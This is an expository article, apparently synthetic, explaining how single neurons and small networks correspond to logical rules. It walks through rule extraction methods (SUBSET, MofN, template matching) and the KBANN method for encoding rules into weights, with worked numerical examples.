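# Correspondence between neural network weights and rules of symbolic logic

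## Neurons, logical rules and the two directions of translation

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many copies of one simple part, the neuron. What the network learns from its training examples is stored as a long list of numbers. Symbolic logic is a notation for statements that are either true or false, and for combining them with "and", "or" and "not". For a small network, a person can often translate between the numbers and logic with pencil and paper, turning the numbers into a rule such as "if at least two of these three conditions hold, then yes", or turning a rule into numbers. d'Avila Garcez and Odense note in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) that the paper usually credited with founding artificial neural networks already treated them as a kind of logical system.

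### What a neuron computes

A neuron takes in several numbers, its inputs. It multiplies each input by a number of its own, the weight of that input, and adds up the results. If the sum exceeds one further number, the threshold, the neuron becomes active. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and threshold T, the condition for activity is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > T

An input with a positive weight pushes the neuron towards activity, one with a negative weight pushes it away, and one with weight zero has no effect. Many papers move the threshold T to the left-hand side and call its negative, −T, the bias. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, describes the bias as the neuron's predisposition towards a high or low activation before any signal arrives. Other papers use "bias" for T itself, so readers need to check the sign before comparing formulas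 from different papers.

What the neuron then passes on depends on its output function. Write z for the sum minus the threshold, so that z is positive when the sum exceeds the threshold and negative when it falls short. Three output functions matter for what follows:

- The step function gives 1 when z is above zero and 0 otherwise.
- The sigmoid function gives 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which climbs smoothly from near 0 to near 1 and passes through 0.5 exactly at the threshold.
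- The ReLU (rectified linear unit) gives z itself when z is above zero and 0 otherwise.

The step function is the easiest to read as logic because its output is already a yes or a no, but it is awkward to train. Training usually changes the weights a little at a time in whatever direction reduces the network's errors, and a function that is flat everywhere except for one jump doesn't indicate that direction. The sigmoid solves this problem by replacing the jump with a smooth curve. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, list the sigmoid and the ReLU among the most popular output functions.

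Neurons are usually arranged in layers. The input layer holds the data, the output layer holds the result, and any layers between them are hidden layers, made up of hidden neurons. Most of the literature on rules deals with feedforward networks, in which signals travel only from the inputs towards the outputs. Hidden neurons combine the raw inputs into intermediate quantities, which later neurons use as inputs.

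### The vocabulary of rules

Propositional logic, the simplest branch of symbolic logic, works with conditions that are either true or false. A AND B is true when both conditions are true, A OR B when at least one of them is, and NOT A when A is false. A literal is a condition or its negation, such as A or NOT A. An if-then rule attaches a conclusion to a combination of literals. The survey *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "if it is raining and there is no roof, then the floor is wet."

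Several rules often share one conclusion. "If A and B, then yes", "if A and C, then yes" and "if B and C, then yes" together amount to a single formula:

(A AND B) OR (A AND C) OR (B AND C)

A formula of this shape, an OR of ANDs of literals, is in disjunctive normal form, or DNF. This one is equivalent to a shorter M-of-N rule, "at least two of A, B and C". Every yes-or-no function of yes-or-no inputs has a DNF, except that a function which never gives yes leaves an empty list of rules. One can construct the DNF by listing all combinations of inputs, keeping those for which the answer is yes, turning each into an AND of literals, and joining them with OR. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ combinations, so this method is easy for three inputs but impractical for three hundred.

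Conditions can also come from measurements. Ciatto and colleagues observe that a comparison between a number and a constant, such as "the temperature is above 38 degrees", is either true or false and can therefore serve as a single condition. Propositional logic can thus describe numerical data, provided someone has chosen the thresholds.

### AND, OR, NOT and XOR

A neuron with a step output can compute logical operations on two inputs, A and B, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. If both weights are 1, the weighted sum is the number of true inputs, and the threshold determines which operation the neuron computes.

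| A | B | Sum | Threshold 1.5 (AND) | Threshold 0.5 (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A neuron can compute NOT with one input of weight −1 and a threshold of −0.5. When the input is 0, the sum is 0, which exceeds the threshold, so the neuron is active. When the input is 1, the sum is −1, which is below the threshold, so the neuron is inactive.

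With a sigmoid, the same AND neuron outputs about 0.18 when neither input is true, 0.38 when one is, and 0.62 when both are. Counting everything above 0.5 as "yes" still recovers AND, but the outputs themselves are graded. Multiplying the weights and the threshold by ten changes the last two figures to 0.007 and 0.993, which is nearly a clean step. With a ReLU and the original weights and threshold, the outputs are 0, 0 and 0.5. How closely a neuron resembles a logical operation therefore depends on the size of its weights and on its output function, as well as on which side of the threshold the sum falls.

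A single neuron cannot compute some functions, whatever its weights. The standard example is XOR ("exclusive or"), which is true when exactly one of A and B is true. Suppose a neuron with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold T computed XOR. It must be inactive when both inputs are false, so T ≥ 0. It must be active when only one input is true, so w₁ > T and w₂ > T. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ > 2T ≥ T, so the neuron is also active when both inputs are true, but XOR is false in that case.

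We can see this geometrically by treating the four input combinations as the corners of a square. A single neuron divides the square with one straight line and outputs yes on one side of it, but no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. Craven, citing Minsky and Papert (1969), makes the general point that a network with only inputs and outputs can represent only linear boundaries, and that anything more complicated needs hidden neurons.

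Two hidden neurons are enough. The first, h₁, has weight 1 on A, weight −1 on B and threshold 0.5, so it computes A AND NOT B. The second, h₂, has weight −1 on A, weight 1 on B and the same threshold, so it computes B AND NOT A. The output neuron is the OR neuron from above, with h₁ and h₂ as its inputs.

| A | B | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
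| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This network implements a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF). Each hidden neuron computes one AND of literals, and the output neuron combines them with OR, which gives (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A).

### What McCulloch and Pitts showed in 1943

The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts wanted a theory of the brain. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), they assumed that a nerve cell either fires or does not, that a fixed number of its exciting inputs must be active together to make it fire, and that a single active inhibiting input prevents it from firing. They also proved that an inhibiting input that only raises this threshold, much as a negative weight does today, leads to the same class of formulas, apart from differences in timing. They then set out to calculate what any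 given network does and to find a network that does what a given formula specifies.

For networks without loops, they solved both. To translate a network into a formula, they first write a formula for each neuron. This formula covers every set of exciting inputs strong enough to exceed the neuron's threshold. It joins the members of each set with AND, joins the sets with OR, and requires that no inhibiting input is active. They then replace each neuron mentioned in a formula with its own formula until only the network's inputs remain. Translating a formula into a network takes four building blocks: a neuron that repeats its input one time step later, and neurons for OR, for AND, and for "A and not B". Chaining these together produces a network for any formula of a certain class.

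The only restriction on the class is that a formula must be false when all its conditions are false. This is because thresholds in the 1943 model are positive, so a neuron with no active inputs does not fire. XOR meets this restriction, but NOT on its own does not. The NOT neuron described earlier avoids the problem by using a negative threshold.

McCulloch and Pitts's worked example is an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin for a moment, but only cold if it stays there. They wrote this as two formulas. Heat is felt if the heat receptor fired one step ago, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago and not two steps ago. Cold is felt if the cold receptor fired at both of the last two steps. They then combined their building blocks into a network that satisfies both formulas.

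Loops make translation much harder, because activity can circulate in them indefinitely and a formula may have to refer to events arbitrarily far in the past. Even without loops, the correspondence is not one-to-one. The 1943 paper notes that indefinitely many different networks realise any one formula, so a formula specifies what a network does but not how it is wired. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, calls it folklore that circuits of logical operations and networks of step neurons can be translated efficiently into each other, even when every weight and bias has to be −1, 0 or 1.

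### From rules to weights, and from weights to rules

Each of the two problems of 1943 now has its own body of research. Translating rules into weights, called encoding or injection, means building existing knowledge into a network before or during training. Rule extraction works in the other direction, producing explicit rules that describe what a trained network does. Ciatto and colleagues reviewed 117 methods for injection and 132 for extraction. Some of the injection methods do not set weights directly and only penalise the network during training when its outputs violate the rules.

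Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, describe a three-step process that uses both directions of translation to improve an imperfect set of rules: inserting the rules into a network, refining the network, and extracting the refined rules. D'Avila Garcez and Odense call the repeated version of this process the neurosymbolic cycle.

Extracting rules from a network is considerably harder than writing rules into one. Someone writing rules in chooses the weights, keeps them to convenient values, and knows what each hidden neuron is for, while someone extracting rules has to work with the weights that training produced. Craven gives several reasons why these are hard to read: typical networks of the time had hundreds or thousands of them, the effect of one input often depends on the values of others, and a meaningful property of the data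 may correspond to a pattern across many hidden neurons rather than to a single one.

### Reading the weights or watching the behaviour

Weight-based extraction, called decompositional in the literature, finds a rule for each hidden neuron and each output neuron and then combines these into rules that link inputs to outputs, much as the 1943 procedure does. Behaviour-based extraction, called pedagogical, feeds inputs to the network, records the outputs, and looks for rules that reproduce them, without examining the network's internal workings. El Mekkaoui and colleagues also list an "eclectic" group, whose methods examine the hidden neurons but state their rules directly in terms of inputs and outputs.

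XOR shows the difference between behaviour-based and weight-based methods. The network above computes it, and so does a second network with one hidden neuron for A OR B, one for A AND B, and an output neuron that is active when the OR neuron is active and the AND neuron is not (weights 1 and −1, threshold 0.5). A behaviour-based method that tries all four inputs gets the same outputs from both networks, so it returns the same rules for both. A weight-based method returns (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A) for the first network and (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B) for the second. These formulas are logically equivalent, but each reflects how its network computes XOR.

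Behaviour-based methods can in principle handle any classifier, since they need only its outputs, and nearly half of the extraction methods that Ciatto and colleagues surveyed are of this kind. *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* presents a well-known method that produces a decision tree, a branching series of questions in which each path from the first question to an answer is an if-then rule. When there are many inputs, however, such a method can try only a small fraction of their combinations, and its rules may be wrong about the rest. Weight-based methods analyse the network's mechanism directly, but their search through combinations of inputs grows exponentially. According to *NEUROLOGIC* (2025), which proposes a hybrid of the two approaches, weight-based methods typically scale only to very small networks.

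### Three standards for a set of extracted rules

Researchers judge extracted rules by accuracy, fidelity and comprehensibility. Accuracy is the share of cases not used in training on which the rules give the correct answer. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rules give the same answer as the network, whether or not that answer is correct. Comprehensibility is how easily a person can understand the rules.

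Rule sets with the same fidelity to a network can differ in accuracy. Suppose a network gets 90 out of 100 new cases right on some yes-or-no question, and the extracted rules agree with it on 95. If the network is wrong in all five disagreements, the rules get 95 cases right; if it is right in all five, they get 85. The higher accuracy is useful to someone who wants a good classifier, but for someone who wants to know what the network does, all five disagreements are errors, because a perfect rule set would reproduce the network's mistakes too. Wurm points out that "fidelity" in older papers often refers to agreement with the training data, not with the network.

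Rule extraction can in principle reach a fidelity of 100 per cent for networks with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. Craven notes that a finite set of if-then rules always describes such a network exactly, because it has only finitely many possible inputs. The obstacle is usually the length of that set or the time it takes to find it. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) attributes an "irreducible fidelity gap" to methods that train an ordinary network first and approximate it by rules afterwards, but "irreducible" is too strong for networks of this kind. As an alternative to those methods, the paper offers networks whose weights translate exactly into a formula.

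Most studies also use length to measure comprehensibility, because it is easy to count. El Mekkaoui and colleagues define comprehensibility by the number of rules and the number of conditions per rule, which is a rough proxy. The machine-learning researcher Michalski, whom Craven quotes, set a higher standard in 1983, asking for descriptions like those a human expert might produce, with parts that translate directly into natural language. A formula becomes a plain-language statement only when its symbols have names. Without the key to its letters, the rule about the wet floor is just "if p and not q, then r", which is short and correct, but a reader can't tell that it is about a wet floor.

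## Reading a single neuron as a rule

For every combination of yes-or-no inputs, a neuron with a step output returns yes or no, depending on whether its weighted sum exceeds the threshold. The neuron therefore computes a Boolean function, which can be written exactly in disjunctive normal form (DNF), but finding a formula short enough to be worth reading takes work.

### Sets of inputs that guarantee activity

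Listing every combination of inputs that activates the neuron gives a correct but redundant formula. For example, a neuron with weight 3 on A, weight 1 on B and threshold 2 yields two rules, "if A and B" and "if A and not B", although A alone is enough because the sum exceeds 2 whether or not B is true. Towell and Shavlik therefore describe rule extraction as a search for sets of inputs whose weights guarantee that the sum exceeds the threshold, regardless of the other inputs.

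One calculation can show whether a rule holds for every combination of the inputs it omits. In the worst case, the omitted inputs with positive weights are off and those with negative weights are on. If the sum still exceeds the threshold, the rule holds for all the other combinations too.

The signs of the weights narrow the search. Switching on an input with a positive weight can only raise the sum, so a rule never needs to negate that input. Likewise, an input with a negative weight only needs to appear negated. Each input is then either included in a rule or left out, which leaves 2ⁿ possible conjunctions (ANDs of literals) for n inputs instead of 3ⁿ. For ten inputs, that is 1,024 instead of 59,049.

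Negative weights can also disappear altogether. Liu, Melkman and Akutsu (2020), in *Extracting Boolean and Probabilistic Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, replace an input that has a negative weight by its negation, make the weight positive, and raise the threshold by the same amount. (In their version a neuron is active when the sum reaches the threshold as well as when it exceeds it; the examples below that come from them keep this convention.) Their illustration is the neuron

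3x₁ − 5x₂ + 6x₃ ≥ 5

which becomes

6x₃ + 5(not-x₂) + 3x₁ ≥ 10

The rule is easy to find in the second form. The weights 6 and 5 add up to 11, which is above the threshold of 10, but neither 6 + 3 nor 5 + 3 reaches it. So the neuron computes "x₃ and not x₂", and x₁ never affects the result, even though its weight of 3 is far from zero.

### The SUBSET algorithm

The most direct extraction method tries every set of conditions, starting with the smallest. Saito and Nakano published such a search in a 1988 paper on medical diagnosis. Fu published another in *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets* (1991), and Towell and Shavlik wrote their own version, SUBSET, to compare with their newer method.

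Suppose a neuron for the conclusion A has weight +1 on each of B, C and D, weight −1 on E, and threshold 1.5. The available conditions are B, C, D and not-E. For each set of conditions, the search calculates the lowest sum the neuron could receive when those conditions hold.

| Conditions in the rule | Lowest possible sum | Above 1.5? |
|---|---|---|
| B alone (likewise C or D) | 1 − 1 = 0 | no |
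| not-E alone | 0 | no |
| B and C (likewise any two of B, C, D) | 2 − 1 = 1 | no |
| B and not-E (likewise C or D with not-E) | 1 | no |
| B, C and D | 3 − 1 = 2 | yes |
| B, C and not-E | 2 | yes |
| B, D and not-E | 2 | yes |
| C, D and not-E | 2 | yes |
| B, C, D and not-E | 3 | yes |

The search finds five conjunctions. It then deletes the last one, because any input that satisfies all four conditions already satisfies each of the shorter rules. The four that remain are exactly the ways of choosing three conditions out of four, so they amount to one M-of-N rule:

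if at least 3 of {B, C, D, not-E}, then A

Rewriting the condition for activity without the negative weight confirms this. It becomes B + C + D + (not-E) > 2.5, which holds when at least three of the four terms are true. Any threshold from 1 up to but not including 2 in the original neuron gives the same rule, so one cannot recover the 1.5 from the rule alone.

To save time, Towell and Shavlik's version searches the positive weights before the negative ones. It first collects sets of positive weights whose sum exceeds the threshold, such as {B, C}, with a sum of 2. For each of these, it then looks for sets of negative weights large enough to cancel the surplus. The surplus of {B, C} is 0.5, and E can cancel it, so the rule has to exclude E. The surplus of {B, C, D} is 1.5, which E can't cancel, so that rule needs no exclusion.

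Fu's KT algorithm also finds disconfirming rules, which guarantee that the conclusion is false. Any two of not-B, not-C, not-D and E are enough to keep the neuron above inactive, which gives six disconfirming rules, compared with four confirming ones.

In all these searches, the number of possible subsets roughly doubles with each added condition. Four conditions have 15 non-empty subsets, ten have 1,023, and thirty have more than a billion. Saito and Nakano therefore allowed at most four conditions per rule, but according to Towell and Shavlik, they still extracted more than 400 rules for one output of a network with 23 outputs. Such a limit is also safe only if no important rule is longer, and in one of Towell and Shavlik's own problems, the lowest safe limit could have required examining more than 100,000 sets. Towell and Shavlik instead limited the number of rules that SUBSET could collect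 for each neuron. This keeps the search manageable, but a neuron with more rules than the limit gets an incomplete description.

### Why the form of the rule matters

A faster computer would shorten the search, but it wouldn't shorten the answer. Consider a neuron with 21 inputs, a weight of 1 on each, and threshold 10.5. Its M-of-N rule is "at least 11 of 21", a simple majority vote. In DNF, the same rule needs one conjunction for every set of 11 inputs:

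21! / (11! × 10!) = 352,716

No DNF for this neuron is shorter. Each conjunction must require at least 11 inputs to be true, because one that required fewer would be satisfied in some case with only 10 true inputs, where the answer should be no. When exactly 11 inputs are true, the conjunction that covers that case must require those 11, so it can't cover any other case with exactly 11 true inputs. Every set of 11 therefore needs its own conjunction, and together these conjunctions contain nearly 3.9 million conditions, whereas the neuron consists of 22 numbers.

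DNF can express every M-of-N rule, but M-of-N notation is shorter for the cases between OR (M = 1) and AND (M = N). A neuron with roughly equal weights naturally produces these cases, since its weighted sum is approximately the number of true inputs multiplied by a constant.

Deciding whether a neuron is exactly an M-of-N rule is easy. Liu and colleagues first remove negative weights and sort the rest by size. The neuron is equivalent to "at least M of N" if its M smallest weights together reach the threshold and its M − 1 largest weights together do not, because any M inputs then activate it but fewer never do. For weights of 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 with threshold 0.8, the two smallest sum to exactly 0.8 and the largest alone falls short, so the rule is "at least 2 of 5". An earlier algorithm by Tsukimoto, which returns DNF, lists all ten pairs for the same neuron.

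The test is exact, but an irrelevant input can make it fail. Liu and colleagues give the example of weights 12, 11, 11, 10, 10, 10 and 1 with threshold 29. Any three of the first six inputs reach 29, and no two of them do even with the seventh, so the rule is "at least 3 of the first six". But the test considers all seven inputs together and fails because the three smallest weights sum to only 21. Their algorithm then splits the problem by whether the first input is true, then by the second, and so on, and produces a nested formula with 34 conditions. Deleting the irrelevant seventh input beforehand would have left a one-line rule.

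The same paper also covers neurons where the input with the largest weight, x₁, is either sufficient or necessary to reach the threshold. If x₁ is sufficient, the rule is "x₁ or a rule on the remaining inputs". If x₁ is necessary, the rule is "x₁ and a rule on the remaining inputs". Repeating the step on the remaining inputs can produce a compact chain of conditions. For example, a neuron with weights 0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 and a threshold of 1 gives "x₁ and x₂ and at least one of the other four".

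Many neurons fit neither pattern. Liu and colleagues cite a lower bound of 2^(n(n−1)/2) on the number of Boolean functions that a single neuron with n inputs can compute, while at most n! × 5ⁿ functions are chains. At 30 inputs, the first number is 2⁴³⁵ and the second is about 2¹⁷⁷, so almost none of the functions a neuron can compute are chains. Trained neurons are not a random sample of the possible ones, so the count doesn't measure how often short rules occur in practice. It does mean that an exact method must sometimes return a long result. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues takes exponential time in the worst case.

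### The MofN algorithm

Towell and Shavlik noticed that SUBSET's long lists often contained M-of-N rules in disguise, as in the example with B, C, D and not-E. Their MofN algorithm looks for such rules directly. It rests on the idea that inputs with similar weights are interchangeable, so that only the number of true inputs in each group matters. It has six steps:

1. Group the weights of each neuron. Each weight starts as its own group, and the algorithm keeps merging the two closest groups until no two are closer than 0.25.
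2. Replace every weight in a group by the group's average.
3. Eliminate groups that make no difference. One check compares the most a group can contribute with the sums that the other groups can produce, and removes the group if it can never tip the balance. A second check runs the training examples through the network with the group switched off, and removes the group if no example needs it.
4. Re-tune the thresholds. The first three steps can change when a neuron is active, so the algorithm freezes the weights and retrains only the thresholds, using a sigmoid at least five times as steep as usual to bring the neurons closer to steps.
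5. Write out each neuron as a rule that compares a weighted count with a threshold.
6. Simplify the rule by removing the numbers, where this is possible without producing more than five rules.

The sixth step is easiest to follow on an example from Towell and Shavlik. After the first five steps, a neuron for A has become the inequality

10 < 5.1 × (number true among B, C, D, E) + 3.5 × (number true among X, Y, Z)

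Seven inputs have 128 combinations, but only the two counts matter, and these have 5 × 4 = 20 combinations. The sums for the first three values of the B–E count are enough to find the rule.

| True among B, C, D, E | None of X, Y, Z | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.5 | 7.0 | **10.5** |
| One | 5.1 | 8.6 | **12.1** | **15.6** |
| Two | **10.2** | **13.7** | **17.2** | **20.7** |

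The sums in bold exceed 10, and larger counts only add to them. Reading off the smallest combinations that succeed gives three rules:

- A if at least 2 of {B, C, D, E}
- A if at least 1 of {B, C, D, E} and at least 2 of {X, Y, Z}
- A if X and Y and Z

Expanding these three rules into plain conjunctions would give 6 + 12 + 1 = 19 rules. The three rules reproduce the inequality exactly, so any disagreement with the original neuron comes from the earlier steps.

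Such disagreements do occur, and an example in Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991), in *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, lets us trace one. Their neuron has the weights 6.2, 6.0, 6.0, 3.5, 3.3, 3.3 and 3.1, and threshold 10. An early version of the algorithm turns it into

6.1 × (number true among B, C, E) + 3.2 × (number true among A, D, F, G) > 10

Any three inputs from the second group now contribute 9.6, which is too little, but in the original neuron the three largest weights in that group sum to 10.1, which is enough. Averaging has therefore changed the output for one of the 128 combinations. Adjusting the threshold can't fix this, because the new rule gives every input in a group the same weight. A threshold below 9.6 would correct that combination, but the rule would then also be satisfied by the group's three other triples, which don't activate the original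 neuron.

MofN makes errors of this kind, but it is much faster than SUBSET. Towell and Shavlik describe SUBSET's running time as exponential in the number of links entering a neuron and MofN's as approximately cubic. Going from 10 links to 20 multiplies a cubic running time by 8 and the number of subsets by about 1,000. The cubic figure is an estimate because the re-tuning step uses backpropagation, the standard procedure for adjusting a network in small steps to reduce its errors, and backpropagation's running time has no exact formula. Towell and Shavlik cite a rule of thumb from Hinton that it usually grows with the cube of the number of links. They add that re-tuning takes much less computation than the original training, because only the thresholds change and usually fewer than a tenth of the links are left.

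MofN also depends on the weights forming groups, a requirement that Towell and Shavlik list among the method's limitations. They developed it for networks whose initial weights came from a set of rules, where training tends to leave the weights in loose clusters. If the weights are spread out evenly, the algorithm either keeps many small groups, producing a complicated inequality, or merges weights that differ considerably.

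### Matching weights to templates

When the sixth step would produce more than five rules, MofN leaves the inequality as it is. In *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, Alexander and Mozer object that the result is hardly symbolic. They quote a rule from one of Towell and Shavlik's DNA experiments that has seven groups of conditions, each with its own weight, and point out that people may find it hard to interpret or reason about. Their own method always returns a purely logical rule, the one whose ideal weights lie closest to the neuron's actual weights.

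The ideal weights for a rule are called its template. For inputs of 0 and 1, the template of an M-of-N rule has weight p on each plain condition, −p on each negated condition and 0 on everything else, and its threshold is

(M − 0.5 − number of negated conditions) × p

The number p can be chosen freely. For "at least 3 of {B, C, D, not-E}" and p = 1, the formula gives weights of 1, 1, 1 and −1 and a threshold of 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which is the neuron from the SUBSET example.

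Comparing a neuron with every template would be impractical, because k inputs allow 2k × 3^(k−1) different M-of-N rules. That is 393,660 for ten inputs and more than 46 billion for twenty. Alexander and Mozer avoid checking most of them by coding "no" as −1 instead of 0. The template's threshold is then (2M − N − 1) × p, whatever the number of negated conditions. For each choice of M and N, they need to check only the template that uses the N largest weights, ignoring sign, and gives each condition the sign of its weight. They also discard templates whose threshold has the wrong sign. This leaves 30 templates for ten inputs and 110 for twenty.

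For each candidate, a formula gives the p that brings the template as close as possible to the real weights. With c = 2M − N − 1 and T for the neuron's threshold, it is

p = (sum of the N largest weights, ignoring sign, + c × T) / (N + c²)

Four templates qualify for a neuron with weights 4.1, 3.9 and 0.4 on inputs A, B and C, each coded as −1 or 1, and a threshold of 3.8. The error in the last column is Alexander and Mozer's measure of fit, the squared distance between template and neuron divided by the squared length of the neuron's weight vector. Both the distance and the length include the threshold.

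| Rule | Best p | Squared distance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.10 | 29.81 | 64% |
| A and B | 3.93 | 0.21 | 0.4% |
| At least 2 of {A, B, C} | 2.80 | 23.10 | 50% |
| A and B and C | 2.29 | 10.05 | 22% |

"A and B" is easily the best candidate, and the neuron computes exactly this rule, since the sum is at least 7.6 when both are true and at most 0.6 otherwise.

The template closest to a neuron's weights can still give different answers from the neuron. Suppose the weights are 7, 3 and 3 and the threshold is 0. The first input always decides the result, since the other two can contribute at most 6 against it, so the correct rule is "A". But the squared distance from the neuron to the template for A alone is 18, while the squared distance to the template for "at least 2 of 3" is only 10.7. The method therefore returns the majority rule, which is wrong for two of the eight input combinations.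 The error of fit, 16 per cent, is some warning of this. In Alexander and Mozer's tests on small logic problems, where the extracted rules were correct on every input, the average error never exceeded 2.2 per cent.

The method also covers rules in which an M-of-N expression is joined to a few further conditions by AND or OR. This raises the number of templates to 150 for ten inputs and 1,250 for twenty. Alexander and Mozer extracted one such rule from networks trained to predict a politician's party from 16 votes in the US Congress. The rule, which was the one they extracted most often, classifies a politician as a Democrat if they cast at least five of six particular votes, or a particular vote on freezing physicians' fees. The extracted rules classified 95.9 per cent of new cases correctly, and the networks 95.7 per cent. Alexander and Mozer nevertheless expect Towell and Shavlik's method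 to be generally more accurate, and recommend their own for readers who prefer the nearest logical description to a precise numerical one.

### When outputs are not close to 0 or 1

Everything so far assumes that an input contributes either its full weight or nothing. This is true of raw yes-or-no data but may not be true of outputs from other neurons, because a sigmoid can produce any value between 0 and 1.

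The rule with threshold 10 can mislead if the neuron has an ordinary sigmoid, because its output then depends on how far the sum exceeds the threshold. Two true inputs among B, C, D and E give a sum of 10.2 and an output of 0.55. One of them together with two of X, Y and Z gives 12.1 and an output of 0.89. Both count as "A is true". Now suppose a later neuron has weight 4 on A and threshold 3, so that its extracted rule is "if A, then yes". An output of 0.89 contributes 3.56 and makes the later neuron active, but an output of 0.55 contributes only 2.2 and doesn't. The extracted rule therefore holds for only one of these two ways of making A true. A sigmoid five times as steep raises 0.55 to 0.73, which contributes 2.92 and is still just below the threshold.

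Values in the middle can also cause the opposite error. An OR neuron with two weights of 1 and a threshold of 0.5 becomes active when both inputs are 0.3, although each 0.3 counts as "no".

Whether a hidden neuron's output stays near 0 or 1 depends on how the network was made. Towell and colleagues found that neurons built from existing rules almost always ended up near 0 or 1 after training. Extra hidden neurons that started from small random weights did so less reliably, and the researchers occasionally had to push them there by gradually steepening their sigmoids during training. This makes the extraction sounder, but the resulting rules describe the specially trained network, and an ordinary one might have behaved differently. Alexander and Mozer's p provides a check that doesn't change the network. A small p means that the neuron operates on the gently sloping middle part of its sigmoid,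 where reading it as a yes or a no is least justified.

Another option is to drop the assumption. The method in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* gives each neuron a range of possible output values and gradually narrows these ranges using the connections between neurons. If no set of outputs fits all the ranges, the situation they describe cannot occur. One can therefore prove a rule without rounding by assuming that its conditions hold and its conclusion fails, then showing that the resulting ranges are incompatible.

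### When many small weights add up

The remaining problem occurs even when every input is exactly yes or no. Towell and Shavlik attribute most errors in extracted rules to low-weight links, which are individually too weak to appear in a rule but have effects that add up.

Suppose a neuron has two inputs, A and B, with weight 4 each, forty other inputs with weight 0.1 each, and a threshold of 6. The forty small weights add up to 4, as much as A or B contributes. When only one of A and B is true, the neuron still becomes active if at least 21 of the other forty inputs are true. If every input is true half of the time, independently of the rest, this happens in about 44 per cent of those cases. The rule "A and B", the obvious reading of the weights, therefore agrees with the neuron on only 78 per cent of all inputs, even though each weight it leaves out is one fortieth of each weight it keeps.

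An exact DNF would need more than 262 billion further conjunctions, one for each way of combining A or B with 21 of the small inputs. An exact grouped rule is short: "A and B, or one of them and at least 21 of the other forty". MofN can find this rule if it keeps the small weights as a group. The first check in its elimination step keeps them because together they can change the neuron's output, but the second removes them if no training example depends on them. The extracted rule then fits the training data but misdescribes the neuron on some other inputs. This may even help someone who only wants a good classifier. In Towell and Shavlik's tests on artificial problems, the low-weight links mostly reflected accidents of the training data, and rules without them often reached the correct answer from fewer examples than the network needed.

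Liu and colleagues suggest openly giving up exactness and stating rules as probabilities, such as the probability that the neuron is active given that A is true and B is false. If the inputs are independent and the weights are whole numbers, or decimals scaled up to whole numbers, a program can calculate this without listing every combination. It adds one input at a time and tracks only the probability of each running total. The forty small inputs above have about a trillion combinations but just 41 possible totals. The resulting probability, 0.44, fully accounts for the small weights, but it doesn't show whether the neuron will be active in a particular case.

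## Writing rules into the weights

Writing a single rule into a neuron is easy. It is harder to make many rules work together and to keep them intact as training changes the weights.

KBANN, CILP and Hopfield networks are three designs for writing rules into a network's weights. They share an encoding map, the convention that links a network's states to truth assignments. Each condition has its own neuron, which is active when the condition is true. The designs differ in how they reach a conclusion. KBANN sends signals once through a stack of layers, and CILP sends them around a loop. In a Hopfield network, the neurons influence one another in both directions until their states stop changing.

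### KBANN: a layer for each level of rules

*Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) describes how KBANN turns if-then rules into a feedforward network. Given facts become input neurons, intermediate conclusions become hidden neurons, and final conclusions become output neurons. The rules cannot form a cycle, such as "A if B" together with "B if A". McCulloch and Pitts had already built networks from formulas, and Towell and Shavlik consider their contribution to be training such networks after building them.

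The recipe uses a single number, ω, for the size of all the weights:

- For an AND, each plain condition gets weight ω and each negated condition −ω. The threshold is (P − ½)ω, where P is the number of plain conditions.
- For an OR, each alternative gets weight ω, and the threshold is ω/2.

Towell and Shavlik usually set ω to 4, which worked well in their experiments. The rule "A if B and C and D and not E" then has weights 4, 4, 4 and −4 and threshold 10. The weighted sum is 12 when all four conditions hold and at most 8 when any of them fails, so it always differs from the threshold by at least 2. With a sigmoid, the output is 0.88 when all the conditions hold and at most 0.12 otherwise.

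One of their examples has five rules:

- A if B and Z
- B if C and D
- B if E and F and G
- Z if Y and not X
- Y if S and T

Two of these rules have B as their conclusion, and no single neuron can compute both from C, D, E, F and G. Suppose one could, with threshold T. The weights of C and D would sum to more than T, and so would those of E, F and G, so all five would sum to more than 2T. But C and E together satisfy neither rule, and neither do D, F and G. The weights in each of these groups would therefore sum to at most T, and all five to at most 2T, which is a contradiction. KBANN avoids the problem by giving each rule its own hidden neuron, B′ and B″, and joining the two with an OR.

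| Neuron | Rule | Weights | Threshold | Sigmoid output if only C, D, S and T are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B′ | C and D | 4, 4 | 6 | 0.88 |
| B″ | E and F and G | 4, 4, 4 | 10 | 0.00 |
| B | B′ or B″ | 4, 4 | 2 | 0.82 |
| Y | S and T | 4, 4 | 6 | 0.88 |
| Z | Y and not X | 4, −4 | 2 | 0.82 |
| A | B and Z | 4, 4 | 6 | 0.64 |

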